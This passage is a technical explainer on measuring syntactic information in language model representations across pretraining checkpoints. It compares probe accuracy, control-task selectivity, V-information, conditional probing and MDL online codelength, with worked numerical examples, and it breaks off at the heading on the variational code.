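# Minimum description length and information-theoretic probing of syntax across language model pretraining

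## Why probe accuracy stops being informative early in pretraining

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the words of a text. Developers first train it to predict missing words in a very large body of unlabelled text, a phase called pretraining. Masked language models such as BERT predict words hidden anywhere in a sentence, while autoregressive models such as GPT predict the next word. Although nobody gives the model a grammar, after pretraining its internal state carries a good deal of information about the grammar of the sentence it is processing. Some researchers study when during pretraining that information appears and when it settles, usually with a small classifier called a probe.

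### Models, checkpoints and probes

Most of the models in this research split a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-size BERT. The vector mostly reflects the word itself in the lower layers and also reflects neighbouring words in the higher layers, so "love" gets different vectors in "they love it" and "love hurts".

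At each step of pretraining, the model processes a batch of text and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical checkpoint schedule, used for the Pythia suite, a family of openly released autoregressive models. Each training run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before any training), then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps up to 143,000. The close spacing of the early checkpoints is useful because most of the change in probe accuracy happens in the first few per cent of training.

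To probe a checkpoint, a researcher freezes the model, runs annotated sentences through it, collects the vectors and trains a small classifier to predict the annotation from the vectors alone. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities over the labels:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can combine features of the vector in non-linear ways. Accuracy is the share of unseen examples for which the probe assigns the highest probability to the correct label. Some studies instead report F1, which balances missed labels against false ones. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

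Two tasks serve as running examples. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a category such as noun or verb. The Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus, uses 45 categories. Dependency labelling names the grammatical relation between two words. In an example from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), "I am not sure how reliable that is, though", the word "I" is the nominal subject (*nsubj*) of "sure". Some studies use a related task, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on (its head) instead of naming the relation.

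### The early plateau

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) pretrained ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT whose layers share weights, for a million steps and fitted linear probes to individual layers along the way. F1 for part-of-speech tags and phrase types rose steeply during the first 100,000 steps, then fluctuated without improving. BERT and ELECTRA showed a similar pattern in their runs.

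A year later, *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did the same for RoBERTa, a retuned BERT, using 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Its linear probes read a learned mixture of all layers, and the tasks included part-of-speech tagging and labelling dependency arcs. The first 20% of training produced 97% of the overall improvement on these linguistic tasks. The two results are closer when measured in training sequences rather than steps, because ALBERT's batches held 512 sequences and RoBERTa's 256. Both plateaus begin at or before roughly 51 million sequences.

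The accuracy evidence is more mixed for MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random starting weights. In *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) probed one of these models and a small T5, a model that both encodes and generates text. They averaged all the token vectors of a sentence and trained logistic regression to predict properties of the whole sentence, such as the number of its subject or the depth of its syntactic tree, which is a coarser test than tagging words. They concluded that the models acquire linguistic information early, but the dates they give for MultiBERTs range from step 20,000 for morphology to step 600,000 for the point where accuracy stops changing altogether, and accuracy on their syntactic tasks kept fluctuating. The results are clearer with word-level labels. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein,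 van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that part-of-speech F1 on MultiBERTs passed 90% of its final value within about 10,000 of 2 million steps, and dependency F1 converged near step 100,000.

These results come from small models, mostly from 2020 to 2023, so they are not a reliable guide to timing in current systems. Newer models have shown the same general pattern, though. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues found that F1 rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then stayed stable on most tasks, except in the smallest models.

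### High accuracy without training

A probe can score well on an untrained model, so the plateau is not good evidence that syntax is in place by then. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on vectors from an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word) with all its weights left at their random initial values. The untrained network came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging. It was 8 points behind on supertagging, a harder task with 1,327 labels that nearly amounts to parsing.

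Zhang and Bowman proposed memorisation as the explanation. Random layers still mix the neighbouring words into each vector in a scrambled but consistent way, so a probe with enough labelled examples can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. Two of their other results support this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. When they trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring words from a vector, the classifiers did better with the untrained network's vectors than with those of any trained network.

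Voita and Titov's figures allow an estimate of how much of a probe's score comes from this scrambled context. They used ELMo, a pretrained model with two LSTM-based layers on top of word embeddings (vectors that ignore context), and built a comparison model by keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything above them. On dependency labels, a probe scored 80.9% from the embeddings alone, 90.3% from the first randomised layer and 94.0% from the first trained layer. Random mixing therefore accounts for more than 9 of the 13 points that context adds. For part-of-speech tags, the three scores were 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8%.

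This affects the dating of saturation. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues define convergence as a share of the final score, and Liu and colleagues define their progress measure as a share of the best score (although they phrase the 97% result as a share of the improvement). Both definitions include the accuracy the probe already reaches at step 0. Under a rule of "97% of the best score", Voita and Titov's randomised model would count as having already learned parts of speech, since 95.7 is about 98% of 97.8. A stricter threshold helps somewhat, but the date then depends on differences of a point or less, in a range where accuracy fluctuates anyway. The problem is worst for part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy has the least room to improve. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 systematic review of 147 probing studies, associates part-of-speech and other lexical labels with higher accuracy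 and finds no significant effect for dependency parsing.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For every word type in the vocabulary (a type is a distinct word, a token one occurrence of it) they draw a tag at random, and then give every token of that type the same tag, whatever the context. If "walk" draws *adverb*, every "walk" in the corpus becomes an adverb. They draw the tags in the proportions of the real ones. For heads, each word type draws one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The labels follow no grammar, so a probe can only do well on such a control task by recognising the word and recalling its random label. The measure they derive is

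$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, with default settings, they obtained the following percentages. (A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words.)

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
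| Dependency head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency head | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two part-of-speech probes, but the MLP can memorise nearly anything. When predicting heads, it does slightly better on nonsense labels than on real ones. Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem in a pilot study, where MLP probes scored very high even on a randomly initialised RoBERTa, so they used linear probes.

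The most useful comparison for checkpoints in Hewitt and Liang's paper is between ELMo's second layer and an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from the trained layer and 96.3% from the untrained one, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. The probe on the trained layer had much less access to word identity, so its accuracy had to come from something else. Two sets of vectors can therefore produce nearly the same accuracy for different reasons, and the same could happen with an early checkpoint and a late one.

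Selectivity depends heavily on the probe's settings. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its part-of-speech selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while accuracy barely moved. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that the control labels are too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same label, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's label. The vectors can also raise control accuracy, which selectivity assumes they don't, because they encode which word is which. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels out of a model through a prompt. The method reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite.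 Selectivity can therefore change across checkpoints simply because word identity has become easier or harder to read from the vectors, with no change in how the model encodes syntax.

Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies an adapted version to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Control tasks are useful for checking a probe but poorly suited to tracking when a model learns something during pretraining.

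### Bits, entropy and cross-entropy

Accuracy also discards information that the probe has already computed, because it looks only at which label came first and ignores the probabilities. Information theory has a unit for what is lost. An outcome with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits to communicate: one bit for a fair coin toss, two bits for one of four equally likely options. Entropy is the average cost when the probabilities are correct,

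$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If half the words in a toy language are nouns, a quarter verbs, an eighth adjectives and an eighth determiners, the entropy of its tags is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per word. Encoding the four tags as if they were equally likely would take 2 bits per word.

Cross-entropy is the average cost under a probe's probabilities, which may be wrong. For $n$ examples it is

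$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

that is, the average of $-\log_2$ of whatever probability the probe gave to the right label. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.5 for every word and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The right tag always comes first, so accuracy is 100%, and the cross-entropy is 1 bit per word. At a later checkpoint the probe gives the right tag 0.9. Accuracy is still 100%, but the cross-entropy has dropped to 0.15 bits. Over a thousand words that is 152 bits instead of 1,000, and the accuracy curve is perfectly flat.

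Averaged over the true distribution of vectors and labels, no probe can have a cross-entropy below the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector $X$ is known. But low cross-entropy, like high accuracy, can come from memorisation, because it leaves out the effort needed to obtain the probe, which codelength includes.

### Three meanings of "learned"

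Suppose part-of-speech accuracy is 97% at one checkpoint and still 97% a million steps later. Whether the encoding of syntax has stopped changing depends on what "learned" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

Saying that a model has learned a syntactic label can mean that some probe, with enough capacity and data, can predict the label from the model's vectors. An untrained model very nearly passes this test, as the random baselines show. The test is also weak in principle, because the vectors are a fixed function of the sentence and so cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Liu and colleagues accept this point, which they take from Pimentel and colleagues. By this definition, pretraining adds almost nothing, and learning happens close to step 0.

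"Learned" can also mean easy to extract, either by a simple probe or from few examples. Liu and colleagues explicitly restrict "knowledge" to information that is easy to extract. Zhang and Bowman in effect ran an early, informal test of this view when they cut the probe's training data to 1%, and a gap in probe accuracy immediately appeared between the trained and untrained models. Ease of extraction is a matter of degree, so it can keep improving long after a probe with ample training data has reached its maximum accuracy.

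Finally, a distinction may count as learned only once later checkpoints keep it in the same directions of the vector space. This stability is separate from the effort a probe needs to extract the distinction. If further training merely rotated all the vectors, a new linear probe would do as well as before with no more effort, but the probe from the earlier checkpoint would fail on the new vectors. An accuracy curve would not show the rotation, because the researcher trains a new probe at every checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that in MultiBERTs, both the effort needed to extract part of speech and the directions that encode it kept changing after F1 had converged.

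## Choosing the quantity: mutual information or V-information

Cross-entropy reflects changes that accuracy does not, but it describes one particular probe. Measuring how much a checkpoint's vectors reveal about syntax requires a quantity that depends on the vectors and labels themselves. Shannon's mutual information is the standard choice, but it doesn't help here because it stays the same throughout pretraining. V-information, which does change during pretraining, restricts the same formula to a chosen set of probes.

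### Why mutual information stays flat

The mutual information between a vector $X$ and a label $Y$ is the drop in uncertainty about the label once the vector is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The tags of the toy language above have an entropy of 1.75 bits per word. Vectors that always determine the tag have 1.75 bits of mutual information with the tag, and vectors unrelated to the tags have 0 bits. The term $H(Y \mid X)$ uses the true probabilities, so the formula places no limit on the computation needed to get from the vector to the label.

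As a result, mutual information does not depend on the format of the vectors. No function of $X$ can have more information about $Y$ than $X$ does (the data-processing inequality). If the function is invertible, the inequality also applies in reverse, so the two amounts are equal. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of replacing every sentence with a unique integer. These integers have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do.

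*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applies this to language models under one assumption, that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. The paper defends the assumption by counting. There are only countably many sentences, while vectors come from a continuous space, so even randomly drawn vectors would coincide with probability zero. (It sets aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.) BERT is then invertible, because the sequence of vectors determines the sentence $S$, and two applications of the inequality give

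$$I(S;Y) \ge I(\mathrm{BERT}(S);Y) \ge I(\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S));Y) = I(S;Y)$$

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle term equals them too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a BERT with random weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the assumption for autoregressive transformers. They show that if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, different texts get different final-token vectors with probability one, and that any finite number of gradient descent steps preserves this. They also found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six language models. The proof needs smooth activation functions, and quantisation (rounding numbers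 to a coarse grid) can break the result. The proof does not cover masked models, which still rely on the counting argument. In an autoregressive model, a word's vector depends only on the text up to that word, so it can contain only the information about grammar that this text reveals. This limit is the same at every checkpoint.

Plotted over pretraining, then, mutual information is a horizontal line that starts at full height at step 0. Estimates of it do change, because nobody can compute $H(Y \mid X)$ directly. Researchers substitute the cross-entropy $H_q(Y \mid X)$ of a probe $q$, which gives a lower bound:

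$$I(X;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X)$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* therefore recommends using the best probe available, however complex, to narrow the gap. But if the true mutual information is constant across checkpoints, any rise in the estimate comes entirely from the probe's probabilities getting closer to the true ones.

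The gap can be large enough to reverse a comparison. The same paper trained deep MLP probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText, whose vectors ignore context. For Turkish part-of-speech tags, cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. This could not happen with perfect probes, because the paper assumes that BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. In English, BERT had the lower cross-entropy, at 0.23 bits against 0.39 for tags and 0.45 against 1.00 for dependency labels. The paper concludes that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction, but does not attempt one.

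### Predictive families and V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose V-information as a candidate in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating example is an intercepted, encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Their measure therefore specifies which predictors are available.

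A predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of functions, such as the set of all linear probes. Each function $f$ takes either a vector $x$ or an uninformative null input $\varnothing$ and returns a probability $f[x](y)$ for each label $y$. The family must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that if any of its functions can output a distribution $P$, the family must also contain a function that outputs $P$ for every input. Linear probes satisfy this condition because, when the matrix is set to zero, the constant term alone can produce $P$.

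The V-entropy of the label, without and with the vector, is the lowest average cost in bits that the family can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the average number of bits per label that the family needs without the vector, minus the average number it needs with the vector.

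Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative, because the family always includes predictors that ignore the vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For ordinary probes with an unrestricted constant term, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, which is the same at every checkpoint. The curve of V-information over pretraining is therefore the curve of the best achievable cross-entropy, turned upside down and shifted by a constant.

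Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. In the English present tense, for example, "dogs" and "bark" are plural, while "dog" and "barks" are singular. Suppose a layer's vectors have one coordinate for whether the word ends in *-s* (+1 if it does, −1 if not) and another for whether it is a noun (+1) or a verb (−1), with all four combinations equally common. A word is plural when the coordinates are equal, so together they determine number, and the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than predict 50:50, because neither coordinate alone predicts number and no weighted sum of the two can express whether they are equal. The linear V-information is therefore 0. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates and stores the product, a linear probe can predict number from it, and the linear V-information rises to 1 bit. An MLP probe could have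 extracted the full bit from the earlier layer by computing the product itself.

Pretraining can have the same effect. It can change the weights so that a layer does more of the computation a probe would otherwise have to do, though it cannot add information about a sentence's grammar.

### Estimation from held-out data

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, describe how V-information is usually estimated. The researcher trains one model from the family on the inputs and labels, and another on the labels with a null input. The estimate is the null-input model's cross-entropy on held-out data minus the other model's. For a probe, the tag frequencies in the training data can replace the null-input model.

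The procedure assumes that training and held-out examples come from the same distribution, that there are enough of them, and that training finds the best function in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, who use V-information to measure how online listings influence AI agents, point out that large neural families offer no such guarantee. Linear probes are safer in this respect, because their training loss is convex and has no poor local minimum to get stuck in. Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate computed on $N$ examples. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

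$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times the data. More flexible families have a larger $\mathfrak{R}_N$ and so a looser bound.

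Overfitting lowers the V-information estimate before it lowers accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass, V-information on the test set was at its lowest for every model, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models assigned less probability to the right answers well before they started giving wrong ones. A dip in V-information across pretraining checkpoints could therefore come from an overfitted probe, even if the vectors have lost no information.

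### Rising confidence at constant accuracy

The effect also works in the other direction. Suppose singular and plural words are equally common, so the label entropy is 1 bit, and a probe labels every held-out word correctly at two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Probability on the right label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.80 | 100% | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |
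| Later | 0.95 | 100% | 0.07 bits | 0.93 bits |

The last column holds only if no probe in the family can do better than 0.80 and 0.95. The family of all linear probes contains better ones. Once a linear probe separates two classes perfectly, doubling its weights keeps every prediction right and moves the probability of each correct label closer to 1. The doubling can be repeated indefinitely, so the infimum of the cross-entropy is 0 and V-information is 1 bit at both checkpoints. Getting 0.68 and 0.93 requires a family with a limit on the size of the weights, as in one of the bounds Xu and colleagues work out. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, has a similar effect.

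When the probe's weights are limited, however, the length of the vectors matters. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, and 0.95 to about 2.94. Multiplying every vector by 2.1 would therefore move a probe with no constant term from the first row of the table to the second, without otherwise changing how the vectors are arranged. Rising confidence could therefore also explain an apparent gain in ease of extraction. In real tagging data, classes often overlap and the best linear probe has finite weights, but the better the classes are separated, the more the estimate depends on how the researcher regularised the probe.

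### What the choice of family changes

Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and argue that researchers should choose it for reasons independent of the measurement. The choice determines which changes in the vectors affect V-information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all linear probes, rotating or stretching the vectors leaves V-information unchanged, so a curve of linear V-information, like an accuracy curve, doesn't show changes of direction.

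With MLP probes the curve may level off earlier, since they can do some of the computation that pretraining has not yet built into the model. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two sets of vectors can differ for a restricted probe family but be equivalent for a more expressive one. This could be true of an early and a late checkpoint. A saturation date based on V-information is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the probe family used to estimate it.

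### Conditional probing

For parts of speech, much of a layer's V-information comes from the identity of the word. In the English figures from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe that receives only the word's identity reduces this to 0.64 bits. Any information about context that pretraining adds must therefore show up in those remaining 0.64 bits.

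The common remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline $B$, such as the word's context-free embedding. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and point out a flaw. A layer might encode only the part-of-speech information that the word leaves open, and have dropped the rest. It would score below the word embedding, although it contains exactly the contextual information of interest. Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives $B$ joined to the layer's vector, the other $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, and the difference in cross-entropy estimates

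$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$$

Subtracting the baselined result from the conditional one leaves $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$. This is the information about $Y$ that the baseline still adds to the layer, because the layer has lost it or made it hard for the family $\mathcal{V}$ to extract.

With linear probes on English text, and ELMo's own context-free embeddings as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues obtained these values in bits:

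| Task | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For part of speech, half of the apparent drop from layer 1 to layer 2 disappears once both probes are given the embedding. But the differences are small and the estimates are noisy. On a sentiment task, the conditional value for layer 1 was 0.17 and the baselined value was 0.18, although the true conditional value can't be lower than the baselined one, so a difference of 0.01 bits means little. The pattern is clearer in RoBERTa, where baselined part-of-speech information declines in the later layers, but information absent from the embedding, as estimated by the conditional measure, persists much deeper into the network.

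Hewitt and colleagues compared the layers of finished models. Applied to checkpoints, the method could separate two changes that cancel out in an ordinary probe. In this invented example, word identity alone leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the tag:

| Quantity (bits) | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty given the layer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty given the layer and the word | 0.28 | 0.15 |
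| Baselined result | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional result | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Word information missing from the layer | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Between the two checkpoints, the layer became more informative about context, while word identity became harder to read from it. An ordinary probe would show no change. This trade-off is plausible because Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words are easier to recover from an untrained network than from a trained one.

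A model's embedding layer changes during pretraining, so a baseline taken from each checkpoint would change along with the representations it is compared against. A fixed code for each word type avoids this, but it does not control for the scrambled context that random layers provide. The recipe allows any baseline, so one can instead use the untrained model's vector for the same word in the same sentence. The result at step 0 should then be zero, and anything above zero later is usable information that was not available from the random network.

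### Bayesian mutual information

V-information refers to the best probe in the family, however many labelled examples it takes to find. Needing few examples is the other common sense of "easy to extract", and Hewitt and colleagues say explicitly that V-information does not measure it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a variant that does. They model the probe as a learner that starts with a prior over its weights and updates it on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

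$$I_\theta(X \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid X, d_N)$$

where each $H_\theta$ is the average cost in bits of real labels under the learner's current beliefs. They choose the prior so that the vector makes no difference before any data arrive, and the curve starts at 0. As $N$ grows it approaches the V-information of the family, or the full mutual information if the family contains the true distribution. (Codelength, which adds the cost of the probe to the cost of the labels, instead grows without limit as data accumulate.) Along the way the value can be negative, when a few examples mislead the learner into doing worse with the vector than without it.

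Pimentel and Cotterell traced these curves for parts of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes from one example to a whole treebank. They used the single most probable set of weights instead of the full Bayesian update. For English dependency labels with little data, the values were negative for the BERT-type models and positive for fastText. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting in high-dimensional vectors under a weak prior. With the full treebanks, the part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish, but the dependency curves were still rising.

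Their random word embeddings are the most relevant comparison for checkpoints. In English, tags were far harder to learn from these than from fastText embeddings, but with enough data the random embeddings slowly came close. Two checkpoints could differ in the same way, with a wide gap at a thousand examples and almost none at a hundred thousand. The checkpoint at which probe performance seems to level off would then depend on the size of the probe's training set. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the data in effect measured a single point on such a learning curve.

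### Usable information during training

A limited search of preprints found no study of V-information for syntactic labels across pretraining checkpoints. One may exist under another name, since any paper that reports a probe's held-out cross-entropy at each checkpoint gives nearly the same curve.

The closest work concerns networks other than language models. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the test cross-entropy of a small decoder network from the label entropy, which amounts to estimating V-information. In one experiment, ResNet-18, an image classifier, was trained on pictures of ten kinds of object to predict only whether the object's class number was odd or even. Usable information about odd and even rose towards its maximum of 1 bit. Usable information about the exact class also rose at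 first, then fell from around epoch 100.

Language models do not have to report parts of speech either, although syntax remains useful for predicting words longer than exact classes remained useful for ResNet-18's odd-or-even task. The V-information of a syntactic label could still peak and then decline during pretraining. A rule that dates consolidation by the first checkpoint above a threshold would miss the decline.

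## Computing codelength with the online and variational codes

Codelength includes the effort of finding the probe, which V-information leaves out. It comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest complete message, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Voita and Titov applied the principle to probes and described two ways of computing codelength.

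### The sender and the receiver

Alice and Bob both have the vectors that a language model computed for a set of words. Alice also has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe $p$, the message would cost

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the labels instead of averaged. Nobody has to build the code or send anything, because the sum already gives the length.

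But Bob doesn't have the probe. Alice trained it on labels he has never seen, so the codelength must include the bits needed to send him the probe. If the probe memorises thousands of labels by storing them in its weights, the labels take few bits to send, but the probe itself takes many.

The reference point is the uniform code, which needs no probe. It treats all $K$ classes as equally likely and costs $n\log_2 K$ bits. Compression is the ratio

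$$\text{compression} = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L}$$

where $L$ is the measured codelength, probe included. A higher value means the labels are easier to extract.

Sending a probe by writing out every weight as a 32-bit number takes far too many bits. Voita and Titov's main probe has about 2.07 million weights, so sending it this way would take 66 million bits, while sending all 950,028 part-of-speech tags in their training data with the uniform code would take about 5.2 million. The online code avoids sending the weights at all, and the variational code sends them with very low precision.

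### The online code

The online code (also called the prequential code) relies on the fact that Bob can train a probe too, once he has some labels.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed, and they divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train a probe on that block. They use the same procedure and seed, so they get identical weights.
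4. Alice encodes the second block with this probe, and Bob decodes it.
5. Both train a new probe on the first two blocks, Alice encodes the third block with it, and so on to the end.

If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ labels, the codelength is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

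Voita and Titov end their first block after 0.1% of the dataset. The endpoint then doubles five times to reach 3.2%, and the last five blocks end at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. This requires training ten probes, the last of which is trained on half the data and encodes the other half. The ten training sets add up to about 100% of the data, so with the same number of passes over each, the whole computation takes about as much compute as training one ordinary probe on the full dataset.

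The probe that encodes each block has not seen that block's labels, so memorising earlier labels helps only where they recur. A probe that predicts well after a few hundred examples saves bits on all later blocks. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes the total codelength as the area under the learning curve, which plots loss against number of examples. It also notes that this total is only an upper bound on the joint codelength of labels and model, since another code might be shorter.

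### Two checkpoints with the same final loss

Suppose there are 800 labels in 4 classes. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, or 1,600 bits in total. The labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The numbers below are invented.

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform code) | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
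| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All | 800 | | 500 | | 370 |

Compression is 1,600/500 = 3.2 at checkpoint A and 1,600/370 = 4.3 at checkpoint B. Suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels reaches 0.2 bits per label at both checkpoints. Its accuracy could easily be the same at both, and a researcher who trained only that probe would conclude that nothing had changed.

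The final probe also makes it possible to split the codelength. Its summed loss is the data cost, which is what the labels would cost if Bob already had the weights. The rest is the probe cost:

$$\text{probe cost} = L^{\text{online}} - L_{p_{\text{full}}}$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probe trained on everything. The data cost is 800 × 0.2 = 160 bits at both checkpoints, so the probe cost falls from 340 bits to 210. The fall in codelength is entirely a fall in probe cost.

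The online code sends no weights, so the term "probe cost" needs some justification. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret the difference as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the labels, because it is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without the weights minus the number needed with them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. The four blocks contribute 180, 80, 60 and 20 bits to that area for checkpoint A, and 180, 20, 10 and 0 bits for checkpoint B.

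The first 180 bits are the same at both checkpoints because no probe is used yet. An oversized first block therefore shrinks the relative difference between the checkpoints' codelengths. The effect is small when the first block is 0.1% of the data. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data, that block holds 950 tags and takes about 5 kbits (thousand bits) to encode, out of totals near 100 kbits or more.

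The split between data cost and probe cost is more fragile than the total codelength. The data cost is the final probe's loss on labels it was trained on, so if the probe overfits, the data cost falls and the probe cost rises by the same amount. The total does not change, because it is computed without the final probe.

### The variational code

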